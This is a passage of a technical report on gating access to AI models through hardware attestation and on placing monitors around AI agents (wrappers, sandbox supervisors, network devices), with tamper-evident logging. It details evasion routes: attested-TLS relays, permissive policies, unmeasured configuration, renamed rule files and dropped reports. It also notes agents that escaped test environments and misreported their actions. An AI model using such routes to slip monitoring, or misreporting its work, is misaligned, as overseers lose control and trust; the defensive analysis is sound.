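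Before each inference, the enclave checked with the custodian's server whether the user had reached the query limit set by the custodian. Once the user reached the limit, the model stopped answering until the custodian allowed more queries. The custodian could also make the enclave reject every request by shutting down the server.

Mithril Security demonstrated this with COVIDNet, a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays and is far smaller than a modern language model. The prototype enforced a quota by counting queries, but it did not inspect them for safety. It showed that a provider can still shut off a model running on someone else's machine, as long as the enclave is not compromised. However, the model cannot answer queries while the custodian's server is unreachable.

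### Tying the evidence to the connection

The custodian sent its model to whatever was at the other end of an encrypted connection, and a gate sends a credential or a key in the same way. The verifier therefore needs to confirm that the other end of the connection is inside the machine that produced the report. Linking the connection to that machine is called channel binding.

Most encrypted internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which starts with a handshake in which the two sides agree on secret keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the procedure. The danger is a relay, in which a different machine becomes the real endpoint of the connection while the approved machine supplies the evidence. A machine that only forwards the encrypted traffic does no harm, because the keys and the readable text stay inside the attested machine.

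The firm could use a relay to pass the gate with one approved, monitored machine while using the model from another machine that has no monitor. The evidence would be genuine and pass the verifier's checks. A provider that hosts the model could still end access once it noticed, but with gated weights, the decryption key could reach an unapproved machine, and revoking access later would not recover the weights.

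*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned that, without channel binding, a compromised endpoint could claim the properties of a third system that the attacker also controls. A dishonest customer could do this because it may control both machines.

#### The finding of 2026

Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and his colleagues examined designs that attest during the TLS handshake. These designs differ in what the attested machine puts in the report's free field. The researchers analysed seven choices:

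- a random number from the TLS handshake;
- a separate random number sent as the attestation challenge;
- a value derived from secrets available early in the handshake;
- the server's public key;
- three combinations of the challenge, the early value and the public key.

They modelled each of the seven in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. None prevented a relay, in which an attacker makes the client accept evidence from a machine other than the one it is connected to. Sardar and colleagues say this happens because the two ends of the connection don't share a secret that only they know. The primary paper, by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a European conference on computer security.

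The finding led to a public vulnerability record for Cocos AI, CVE-2026-33697. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), the flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware and had no patch when the record appeared in March 2026. The attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the attested machine uses for TLS, through physical access to the server or through attacks that leak data from the processor. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists the severity as 7.5 out of 10 and the attack as complex.

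A server's certificate or public key identifies one machine only as long as the private key stays inside that machine, which explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls a binding robust if the report includes the server's certificate and weak if it includes only a random number. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* likewise relies on the public key from the handshake. Both are right if the private key stays inside the machine, while Sardar and colleagues consider what happens if an attacker extracts it.

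A key can also be weak from the start. Sardar and colleagues point to a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poorly random numbers while signalling success. An attacker might be able to guess keys that software made from those numbers, and the attestation report would not reveal the weakness.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) identifies two ways to set up a relay: copying an approved machine's keys elsewhere, or using a live protected environment that the checking party's policy accepts. In a gate, the security firm's agent runs in the same virtual machine as the monitor, so the approved image has to prevent both the agent and the firm's administrators from reading the private key. Otherwise, the firm could copy the key out without a hardware attack.

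#### How far the finding reaches

Sardar and colleagues formally modeled only connections in which the server attests, and they make no claim about others. In a gate for a hosted model, the firm's machine would attest, and it would normally be the client. Their result therefore does not prove that such a gate would fail. But their explanation does not depend on which side attests, so a designer would be unwise to assume that the gate is safe. *PRA-TLS* (2026) deals with attesting a client application, as such a gate would require.

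People also disagree about how serious the flaw is. Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Their comparison is a poor guide to relative risk because it includes two attacks, wiretap.fail and TEE.fail, that have no score because nobody gave them a vulnerability record. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the failure was in the method of binding, not in the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare is an engineering executive at Anjuna, which sells a product that he says already avoids the problem, but his distinction is consistent with the vulnerability record. The practical conclusion for a provider is to change the protocol rather than abandon attestation.

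Press coverage mixed the relay with a related attack called diversion, in which an attacker steers the connection to a different machine from the one the client meant to reach. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described both attacks and named Contrast and Meta's private processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* found diversion attacks in Intel's protocol and in a draft standard. The comparable worry for a gate is that the provider expects a report from a machine in a cloud company's building but receives one from a machine in the firm's basement. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a trustworthy organisation vouch for the machine as its own, which would counter diversion and make it much harder to extract a key for a relay.

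#### The repair and the unfinished standard

Sardar and colleagues urge developers to attest after the handshake. By then the two sides share secrets unique to their connection, and the virtual machine can put a value derived from them in the free field along with the challenge. A relay involves two connections with different secrets, so a report made for one would not match the other. *TEE Anchor* expects this approach to prevent relays, although Sardar and colleagues say only that it may.

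Attesting after the handshake suits a gate anyway, because the firm's machine has to supply new evidence every ten minutes. The machine could also create a new key pair at each renewal. Anyone who stole a key would then lose access when the current credential expired, unless they stole the next key too.

Some developers, including the confidential-computing software maker Privasys, have already switched to attestation after the handshake. Privasys archived its handshake-based code in September 2026. That month, Sardar and colleagues said that both Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable.

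The IETF has no finished standard for this. Its SEAT working group is to produce a protocol that lets either side or both attest and binds the evidence to the TLS connection (IETF, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*). The group's milestones start with a document on use cases and end with the protocol. The use-case document, Mihalcea's draft of July 2026, calls channel binding "paramount".

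The group has considered several rival designs. The IETF's *SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) Working Group Agenda* for March 2026 lists a comparison of attestation before, during and after the handshake, along with three protocol proposals. The draft on which one proposal builds was withdrawn in July. Sardar and colleagues say that the draft's successor still does not prevent relays during the handshake, and that the later attestation step it adds makes the earlier one unnecessary. Their document is also a draft, not an agreed IETF position. A provider that built a gate now would have to choose a protocol before the standard exists, and might have to replace it later.

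### When attestation fails during an outage

A machine can fail to attest even when no one is cheating. The verifier may be down, or the firm's network may have failed. The cloud company may have installed firmware that the provider has not yet approved. In the Cohere arrangement, an outage at Intel's service would stop new tokens on Intel hardware, and an outage at NVIDIA's would stop the GPU check on AMD hardware.

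If the gate fails closed, the firm loses access to the model when its current credential expires, even though its monitor is working. The firm might be halfway through testing a client's network, with the client's staff waiting and permission to work only for a limited period. The firm bears this loss unless its contract provides otherwise. The provider loses some revenue and may not control the cause of the failure. NVIDIA's design relies on the operator of the machines for availability.

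Longer-lived credentials would help machines keep access during outages, but they would also slow down revocation. If a machine renews every five minutes, a ten-minute credential always has at least five minutes left, enough to cover a five-minute outage. A 60-minute credential would cover a 55-minute outage. But with the hourly revocation list, a withdrawn version could then keep access for up to 120 minutes instead of 70.

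The provider could instead grant extra time only during an outage, and should do so only when it can confirm that the fault is on its own side or the verifier's. Otherwise, the firm could get extra time by blocking its own machine's reports, and carry on without the monitor. The provider could limit the extension to machines that passed their last check and run a version still on the approved list. It could also switch the firm to an ordinary model with stricter cyber safeguards until the verifier is working again, so that the agent could finish routine work but not write new exploits.

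With gated weights, an outage of the provider's key service may go unnoticed at first, because a machine that already has the key can keep running the model until its permission expires. A machine that restarts needs to contact the service again. If the service is unreachable, the model stays encrypted and the machine cannot run it.

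## Where the monitoring code sits and what it records

A machine that passes all six checks has loaded the approved image. How much this reveals about the agent depends on how the provider built the image, mainly on which of the agent's actions the monitor can see and stop.

### What has to pass through the monitor

An agent exchanges text with a model, calls tools such as a command line, and starts programs that open connections to other machines. Every model call, tool call and outgoing connection has to pass through the monitor, because a monitor that covers only some of them is easy to get around.

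If the security firm's agent writes a script and runs it from the command line, a monitor that checks only tool calls records the instruction to run the file but not the script contacting a server that the client does not own. A monitor on the network connection would record that contact, but it would miss the agent reading saved passwords from the machine's own disk. Monitoring also needs to cover model calls, because when this provider refuses a step, the agent may take it to another company's model.

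The agent must also be unable to switch the monitor off, change its rules or edit its records. This is hard to ensure when the agent has a command line and its job is breaking into computers. The monitor can't rely on the agent's account of its work, either. NVIDIA (2026) notes that some of the agents that escaped from laboratories' test environments misreported what they had done.

Many existing agents would fail these requirements. Over six months of assessments, NVIDIA's AI Red Team repeatedly found the same faults in the agents it could exploit, including tools that let the agent run any code, uncontrolled outgoing connections, and passwords that the agent could read in plain text. An agent that can read the password for a model service can bypass the monitor by calling the service directly. The approved image therefore has to keep such credentials with the monitor and leave the agent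 no route out of the machine except through the monitor.

### Three positions for the monitor

The monitor can be a wrapper around the agent, a supervisor outside the agent's sandbox, or a program on separate hardware that the agent's network traffic must pass through. A sandbox is an area of the machine where a program can use only the files, processes and connections it has permission to use.

| | Wrapper | Supervisor | Separate hardware |
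|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Proof-of-Guardrail | NVIDIA OpenShell | NVIDIA Sentry |
| What it sees best | The text of prompts, tool calls and responses | Files, processes and outgoing requests | Network traffic |
| What it can miss | Actions by programs that the agent starts | The purpose of a permitted action | Actions that stay on the machine |
| What the agent must defeat to disable it | The wrapper, which may share a machine with the agent's tools | The sandbox, and often the operating system's kernel | A second computer |
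| Where the provider's evidence would come from | The virtual machine's report | The virtual machine's report, if the image contains the supervisor and its rules | A separate report from the device |

A monitor closer to the agent has more context for judging an action but is easier for the agent to tamper with. A system can have monitors both near the agent and further away, as NVIDIA's does by combining a supervisor with separate hardware.

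### Proof-of-Guardrail step by step

Jin and colleagues' prototype is a wrapper on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It works as follows.

1. The developer builds an enclave image from public code. The image contains a small Linux kernel, the wrapper, and the guardrail with its settings.
2. Amazon's system measures the image as the enclave starts.
3. A startup script isolates the enclave from the network, starts proxy programs to carry its traffic, and registers the guardrail.
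4. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
5. A user sends an input, x. The agent works on it under the guardrail and produces a response, r.
6. The wrapper hashes the input and the response together and requests a signed report that contains the measurement and this hash:

d = H(x, r)

The user checks that the signature leads to Amazon's root certificate, that the measurement matches the public code, and that d matches the text they sent and received. They can do all of this offline.

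The prototype uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run many kinds of tools. Inside the enclave, a small server acts as OpenClaw's only model service. The server applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs, and gets the model's answers from GPT‑5.1, which runs outside the enclave. Because tool calls begin as model output, the server can inspect a call before the agent carries it out. Jin and colleagues turned off streaming, which shows a response word by word, to make the guardrail simpler to run, but they say that guardrails designed for streamed text would also work.

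#### The tampering tests

Verification caught the change in all 210 of Jin and colleagues' tampering trials. Each kind of change failed a different one of the user's checks. An edited guardrail altered the measurement, an edited report invalidated the signature, and an edited response no longer matched the hash.

These tests cover a dishonest developer who tampers from outside the enclave, but not an agent that attacks the wrapper from inside. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands in the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and they suggest loading only prompts and other material that cannot execute. The security firm could supply its instructions that way, but its agent would still need a command line, so the provider would have to build the tools into the measured image and confine them there.

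#### Time and money

Jin and colleagues timed the system with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checked examples from a set of toxic and ordinary conversations. Loki, a fact-checking tool, picked out the claims in responses to factual questions and searched the web for evidence.

| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
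| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response in that test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response in that test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |
| Producing a report | 98 ms | | |
| Checking a report | 5 ms | | |

They attribute the increases to encryption and the network proxies. The percentages are rough because individual timings varied widely. The choice of guardrail affected the delay far more than the enclave did. Loki takes about 16 seconds on an ordinary machine, and the enclave adds another four. A delay of about 20 seconds at each step would be too long for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, but Llama Guard's half a second would be tolerable.

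The enclave machine costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the ordinary one at $0.0104, mostly because it is a bigger computer. The ordinary machine is only big enough for OpenClaw alone. A firm whose agent already needed a bigger computer would pay much less extra. Neither price includes the model calls, which all went to outside services. Running the enclave machine all year would cost about $1,680, which is unlikely to deter a business customer.

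#### How good the guardrail was

Llama Guard 3 caught 54 of every 100 unsafe items (recall 0.54), and about 41 of every 100 items it flagged were harmless (precision 0.59). A valid proof that this guardrail ran is therefore weak evidence that a response is safe.

The test used toxic conversation, so the figures do not predict how well a monitor would recognise a cyberattack. In the security firm's case, the monitor can avoid much of the problem by comparing each connection with a list of systems the client has authorised, which does not require a model to judge anyone's intentions. A classifier would still be useful for actions that can't be checked against a list, such as copying far more of the client's data than the security test requires.

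Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave, on a service that the wrapper reached over the internet. The measured code specifies how the wrapper calls that service, but the hardware's report does not cover the model that answered. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

### When the provider checks the proof

In Jin and colleagues' system, the verifier is the agent's user, who checks the proof after getting a response and can ignore the response if the check fails. A model provider has to decide before it answers, because it cannot take back a working exploit. The provider would therefore use the report to issue a short-lived credential. The wrapper would keep the matching private key and use it to sign each model call, instead of proving each response.

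Unlike the user, the provider can also ensure that the agent reaches the provider's model only through the wrapper, by answering only calls signed with the wrapper's key. For tool calls, outgoing connections and other companies' models, the provider still relies on the image to confine the agent.

The hash would need different contents too. A hash of the input and the response is enough for a user, but the provider of the agent's main model already sees most of that text and would want the hash to cover the tool calls and connections in between. The timing of proofs would also have to change, because neither the agent nor the customer should decide when a gate gets its evidence. In one version of the prototype, producing a proof is a skill that the agent can use when a question seems important, and the hash then leaves out the user's input.

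Jin and colleagues require a public guardrail so that users can calculate its measurement themselves. They acknowledge that a malicious developer can study the public code and find ways around it. A provider that wrote its own monitor would already know the measurement and could keep parts of the monitor secret, for example by sending an encrypted classifier and releasing the key after attestation. That would make evasion harder, but the customer could not inspect what it was running.

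### Running the monitor's own model in an enclave

If the monitor needs a classifier, the cheapest place to run it is probably the provider's servers. The customer would then have to send the provider every command and file that needed judging, including some that belong to the customer's clients. Running the classifier in the customer's protected environment avoids this but can be slow.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama‑3.1‑8B, an open model of a plausible size (eight billion parameters), inside a Nitro Enclave, which has no GPU. They quantised the model to fit it into memory, storing each weight in four bits instead of the usual sixteen.

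| | CPU enclave, four cores | Ordinary CPU, four cores | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The model ran only about 10 per cent slower in the enclave than on the same number of ordinary cores, but the enclave cost 2.2 times as much because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice the size. Most of the extra cost compared with a GPU came from using a CPU. The ordinary CPU cost about 22 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the GPU, and the enclave about 48 times as much. The GPU also ran the model at full precision, which probably accounts for some of the difference in accuracy.

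For a monitor, the delay would matter more than the cost. If the classifier wrote a 20-token verdict on each action, the verdict alone would take about 11 seconds at the enclave's speed. Verdicts on a thousand actions would take about three hours and cost about $1.16. A GPU with confidential computing would remove most of the delay. Schnabl and colleagues did not build that version, but they think it could reduce the overhead to about five times. On hardware without such a GPU, the monitor would have to rely on fixed rules for most actions and use the model only for doubtful cases.

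### OpenShell, a supervisor outside the sandbox

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw without changes to their code, and it has four parts (NVIDIA, 2026). The gateway manages the sandboxes and their policies, and the sandbox restricts which files and processes the agent can use. The supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests and controls its access to credentials. The policy prover checks proposed permissions against a limit the organisation has set.

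According to NVIDIA's developer guide, the supervisor starts before the agent, sets up the restrictions, and launches the agent as a process with few privileges. Ordinary outgoing traffic goes through a proxy, which checks each request's destination, content and the program that made it. An agent might have permission to read from a service but not to write to it. Model calls go to a local address and the supervisor forwards them, so the agent never handles the model provider's credentials. The supervisor comes close to meeting the design requirement because it covers files and processes as well as model calls and connections.

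NVIDIA's descriptions differ on where the supervisor sits. The developer guide puts it inside each sandbox workload as the parent of the restricted agent process. The company's October account says it runs "completely separate" from the sandbox. The supervisor's position affects how hard it is for the agent to tamper with it. If the agent and supervisor share a kernel, an agent that takes over the kernel can probably disable the supervisor too. OpenShell can also put a sandbox in a small virtual machine, but this would not protect a supervisor inside the same virtual machine.

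#### Who sets the rules

An organisation can change OpenShell's network rules and model routes while the agent is running, but it has to recreate the sandbox to change file and process restrictions. Being able to change rules mid-run is convenient for the organisation, but a model provider would have to be careful, because the security firm could run a genuine, correctly measured copy of OpenShell with a policy that allows every connection.

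To prevent this, the provider could include the policy in the measured image, as Jin and colleagues do with their guardrail's settings. But the firm has a different list of authorised systems for each client, so the provider would have to approve a new image for every job. The policy prover might be more practical. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) explains how to translate OpenShell policies into logical formulas that a solver can analyse. The provider could fix an upper limit in the image, such as no connections to other model services, and let the firm write any policy that stays within it. The solver would check each new policy before it took effect. The limit could not include each client's list of authorised systems, so the provider would still need some evidence of the client's consent.

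#### NVIDIA's test

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports NVIDIA's test of how well OpenShell withstands agents that try to gain more permissions. In ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions, agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository, and an AI reviewer ruled on proposed permissions. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that contained write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

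The result supports having a strict check after the AI reviewer, since the reviewer did make a dangerous mistake. But the company ran the experiment itself, with nine hours of attempts on one repository. The published figures cover decisions about permissions, so they are little help in judging whether an agent could break out of the sandbox. The experiment also treated the agent as the adversary, whereas in gated access the provider also has to worry about the customer, who administers the gateway.

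### Sentry, separate hardware on the network path

Sentry's monitor runs on BlueField‑4, NVIDIA's data processing unit (DPU), a network device with its own processor and software. The agents run on the server's main processor, and the server can reach the model only through the DPU. NVIDIA (2026) says this placement means Sentry can be trusted even when the host cannot. An agent that took complete control of the server would still have to send its model calls through the DPU.

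Sentry includes DOCA Tower, a proxy that inspects traffic in both directions and applies access rules. According to a summary above NVIDIA's post, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, the agent's encrypted connection ends at Tower, which can then read the requests. Sentry also examines the memory of the agent's environment for signs of attack or misbehaviour. NVIDIA claims that if an agent tries to cross its boundary, Sentry can quarantine it within milliseconds.

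Two of these features would complicate attestation-gated access. A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory so that nothing outside it can read it, and "outside" would normally include the DPU. Sentry could then inspect the traffic but would find only ciphertext in memory, unless the virtual machine granted it access.

The proxy is the other difficulty. If Tower ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, the two connections have different secrets, so a report from the virtual machine that is bound to the first would not match the second. Either the DPU itself would have to attest to the provider, or the virtual machine would have to sign its requests in a form that Tower passes on unchanged. If the DPU attested, the provider would need reference values for Tower and its rules, and would depend on whoever administers the DPU.

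#### Availability and attestation

OpenShell 0.1.0 is available as free, open-source software. NVIDIA presents Sentry as an optional reference design, a plan others can use to build systems, and it requires supported hardware. The security firm could install OpenShell on its existing virtual machine, but it could add Sentry only if its cloud company had built servers to the design.

Neither OpenShell nor Sentry appears to offer attestation to a model provider as a condition of access. Help Net Security describes the limits as ones organisations set for their own agents. The summary of NVIDIA's post mentions "attested telemetry" from Sentry, but for forensic investigation and companies' own security platforms. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* reports that Anthropic has worked with NVIDIA on additional security controls, so at least one frontier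 developer knows the platform well. The article does not connect that work with access to Anthropic's models.

A provider could close part of the gap without NVIDIA's help. OpenShell's licence allows anyone to modify it, so a provider could put it in an approved image, fix the upper limit on its policies, and have the confidential virtual machine attest to the whole image. The monitor would still be only software running on the same machine as the agent.

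### What a record contains

All three kinds of monitor can keep a record of what the agent did. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the product logs every decision to allow or deny a request, along with the request's destination, the program that made the request and the reason for the decision. These logs go to the organisation's own gateway. An outsider who received a copy would need a way to tell whether the organisation had edited it.

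Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification for records that outsiders can check. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would govern the specification. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a TRACE record links five kinds of information. The record for a blocked connection by the security firm's agent might contain the following.

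| What TRACE records | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Runtime environment | A confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware, with its firmware version |
| Software | The measurement of the provider's approved image |
| Policies | Version 12 of the client's list of authorised systems |
| Data classifications | Client-confidential |
| Tools | A network scanner, started from the command line |

To investigate an incident, the provider would also want the time, destination and decision, and need to know who was responsible. Biometric Update describes an IBM product for OpenShell that can list a person as the subject of an audit record and the agent as the actor. The firm could then distinguish an employee's instruction from something the agent did on its own.

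TRACE relies on existing internet standards. Its record is an attestation token in a standard IETF format, and it takes the roles of attester, verifier and relying party from RFC 9334. Its transparency ledger, a log where people can add entries but can't secretly remove them, comes from another IETF design that is still a draft. TRACE still needs the monitor to detect the action and write the record.

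#### Protecting the record from later changes

A signature shows who made a record, but it does not reveal that someone has deleted another one. The monitor can make deletions visible by linking the records with the same kind of rule that updates a runtime register:

h_new = H(h_old || record)

Each new value depends on every earlier record. If the firm later removed record 4,211, anyone who recalculated the chain would get a different final value. But a firm that can rewrite its whole log could recalculate the chain too, so someone else has to hold a recent value.

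In a gated service, the provider could collect that value at each renewal. The virtual machine would hash the latest chain value together with the challenge and its public key, and put the result in the report's free field. With SHA-384 and a renewal every ten minutes, the provider would receive 144 values a day of 48 bytes each, or about seven kilobytes. It would learn nothing about the firm's clients from them. If it later asked for the log, it could check that the firm had not changed any entry made before the last renewal.

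The most recent entries are less secure, because a host that stopped the machine just before a renewal could destroy up to ten minutes of records. The monitor could reduce this risk by sending a new chain value before allowing a high-impact action.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, expects that widespread use of TRACE would let people limit an agent's actions and prove which actions it took. The claim about proof is too strong, because a TRACE record can prove only what the measured software wrote down, and an action that bypassed the monitor leaves no entry. How many organisations use TRACE is also unclear. Its reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but download counts include automated and repeated installations.

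### Blocking, logging and reporting

A monitor can block an action, log it on the customer's side or report it to the provider. Attestation can show that the software for any of these is in place, but the three options give the provider different amounts of information and control.

With local blocking alone, nothing about the agent's work leaves the firm's machine. If the agent tries to connect to a system outside the client's list, the monitor blocks the connection. The provider knows from the attestation that the rule was in the image, but it does not learn of the attempt. Many customers would find this arrangement the most acceptable. It is also the only one of the three that stops an action before it does harm, but it stops only actions that the rules anticipate.

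A local log helps the provider investigate actions that the rules allowed. If a company complains of an intrusion and the traffic came from the firm's machine, the provider could ask for the log and check it against the chain values that the provider holds. The firm could refuse, but the values would show that a log had existed, and the provider could treat the refusal as grounds for ending access. But nobody outside the firm looks at the log until someone asks for it, so a week-long attack could be over before the provider knew of it.

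Reporting to the provider allows a faster response. The provider can compare events across sessions and customers, which can help reveal an attack spread over several sessions that each show only part of it. It can also cut off a suspicious customer within about ten minutes by refusing the next renewal. But the provider may receive the names of the firm's clients and details of their weaknesses, and the permitted scope of such monitoring would need to be agreed in advance.

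The monitor could send the provider only part of what it records, such as the number of blocked connections, or the details of an action that broke a particular rule. Three blocked connections in a day might be ordinary mistakes, while 3,000 would justify a request for the log. A provider that relied on counts would still miss an attack that never triggered a block.

The firm or its cloud company controls the network and could drop the monitor's reports while letting model calls through. To deter this, the monitor can number its reports, and the gate can refuse to renew the firm's credential if any number is missing. If a network fault delayed the reports, the monitor could store them and send them before the next renewal.

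## What a valid attestation does not show

If the hardware has no flaws and the security firm's virtual machine passes every attestation check, the model provider knows that the machine loaded the approved image. To conclude that the monitor would catch misuse, the provider must also assume that the measurement covers everything that affects the monitor, that nothing important has changed since launch, that the image was built from the source code the provider reviewed, that the monitor works, and that the misuse happens on this machine.

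### Settings outside the measurement

The firm could pass the gate with a genuine monitor whose rules allow everything, as the OpenShell case showed. The same risk applies to any other setting that the measurement leaves out.

When the host passes a kernel directly to an AMD machine, the launch measurement typically covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, a small temporary file system for startup, and the processor's initial state. It does not cover file systems that the machine mounts from a disk or code that it downloads (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

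An audit of Private Processing, the system behind some of WhatsApp's AI features, shows how such omissions arise. Private Processing summarises messages inside confidential virtual machines so that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, cannot read them. Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits, whose consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system in February 2025 with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 issues and rated eight as high severity.

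Two of the eight came from data that the measurement did not cover. The host gave each virtual machine a disk of configuration files. One file set environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Some of these settings can make the system load extra code into the program. The virtual machine did not validate the file, so a Meta engineer with access to the host could have run malicious code inside the virtual machine, and WhatsApp users' phones would still have accepted the attestation.

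The other omission concerned ACPI tables, which the hypervisor uses to describe the available hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to define a fake device that read and changed the virtual machine's memory during startup, again without altering the measurement.

The danger in Meta's case came from the host, but in gated access it could also come from the customer, who may run the host and will want to configure the machine either way. The security firm has to supply at least its network settings and each client's list of authorised systems.

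Meta fixed the two faults differently. Its startup software now compares the ACPI tables with an expected hash, which the launch measurement covers. The environment variables are still outside the measurement, but the machine accepts only a fixed set of them, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that developers should either measure data or treat it as potentially hostile.

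Validation suits a value such as a network address, which has to differ between machines. It works less well for the list of authorised systems, because an entry can have the right format and still name a company that never agreed to a test.

Hashing the data is not always enough either. Meta's hash of a folder covered the contents of the files, in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names. If a monitor kept its rules in two files called "allowed" and "blocked", the firm could rename "allowed" to "a-old" and "blocked" to "allowed". The hash would stay the same because the contents and their order had not changed, but the monitor might now permit the connections it was supposed to block. Hess and colleagues recorded this issue as unresolved. Meta replied that the folders contain no code that could run on the machine, but a monitor whose rules are data could still be altered this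 way.

A more thorough remedy is to make the measured startup code enforce the configuration. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil commits to a configuration file in the kernel's command line, which the hardware measures, and the first program to run enforces that file. This protects only the settings the designers thought to include, and Gloria Z considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

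Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly resolved four. It left the other eight, which were of low or informational severity. One serious fault it fixed was that phones did not check whether an attestation was fresh. Meta fixed this by putting a random number from the TLS handshake in each report, but Sardar and colleagues later found that this choice, among others, does not prevent relays. Even a careful audit can therefore miss a fault that nobody has recognised yet.

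### Changes after launch

AMD's newest report format shows which of the platform's security mitigations were active at launch and which are active now, but its software measurement dates from the launch, which may have been weeks earlier.

A system can change after it passes attestation. Mao and Chang (2026) point out in *PS-UIE* that software inside a confidential virtual machine may load kernel modules, start new services and bring in new executable code. An agent that writes and runs scripts routinely does some of this.

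Loading a program also does not guarantee that it runs. In Meta's system, a service that verified models and other files could fail without stopping the main service from starting. Meta fixed this by making the main service depend on the verification. In an approved image, the agent should likewise start only after the monitor does, and stop if the monitor stops.

#### Smaller images

One remedy is to remove the means of making changes. Gloria Z recommends an image containing only the kernel, the startup system and the application, with no package manager, command line or remote login. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a similar design. Meta removed non-essential services and the network interfaces, and traffic enters and leaves through a few controlled paths.

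The security firm cannot go this far because its agent needs a command line and a collection of hacking tools. Even with the tools confined to a sandbox, the image would be much larger than Meta's.

#### Recording what loads later

Runtime registers can record software that loads after launch, as long as a trusted component adds each item. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, lists the identity of that component among the questions to ask about any runtime measurement. On Linux, the kernel often does this job, using a feature called the Integrity Measurement Architecture. In that case, an attacker who takes over the kernel can falsify later measurements.

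Mao and Chang's prototype keeps the measuring program out of the kernel's reach. AMD's technology divides a confidential virtual machine into up to four privilege levels, and the prototype runs the measuring program at the highest level and the operating system below it.

1. The kernel intercepts an attempt to start a program, load a code library or make existing memory executable.
2. It passes the request to the measuring program, which hashes the code.
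3. The measuring program compares the hash with its policy and allows or denies the request.
4. It logs the event and ties the log to a virtual register. A distant verifier can send a fresh challenge, replay the log and check that it leads to the register's value.

The prototype covers code that comes from files. Code that a program generates in memory has no file to compare with a reference value. Scripts are also a problem, because the processor runs an approved interpreter, which reads the script as data. Hashing the script would not help much, because the provider could not have already approved a script that the agent wrote a minute ago. The provider has to rely on confinement for the agent's own code.

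#### Measuring again and restarting

If the firm's machine sends a new AMD report every ten minutes, each report repeats the same launch measurement. Repetition reveals changes in the software only if something inside the machine measures it again. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for the TEE in ARM processors, does so whenever this condition holds:

T_current − T_last > interval

A runtime integrity check rehashes the parts of a program that should never change, and blocks the operation or raises an alert if the new hash differs from the original. It covers only those parts, so an attacker could alter the monitor's working data, such as a list of rules in memory, without changing the hash. An attacker could also change the code and restore it between two measurements.

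Restarting the machine clears its memory and loads the approved image again. Meta regularly restarts all the virtual machines in Private Processing, and its base images expire after a few weeks. If the model provider required a daily restart, a change that existed only in memory could last at most a day. The firm would have to schedule long tests around the restarts. An attacker could also return through the same weakness unless the provider had fixed it.

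The provider would also need evidence that the restart had happened, which AMD's measurement does not give. The approved image could include the time since launch in the data it hashes into the report's free field, but this requires a clock that the host cannot slow down. Meta uses an AMD feature that gives the virtual machine a counter the hypervisor cannot influence. The same counter could help gated weights expire on time.

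### From the binary to the source code

The provider's reviewers read source code, but the hardware measures a binary, the machine-readable program that a compiler makes from that code. A matching hash shows that the firm's binary is the same as the approved one, but not that the approved binary came from the code the reviewers read.

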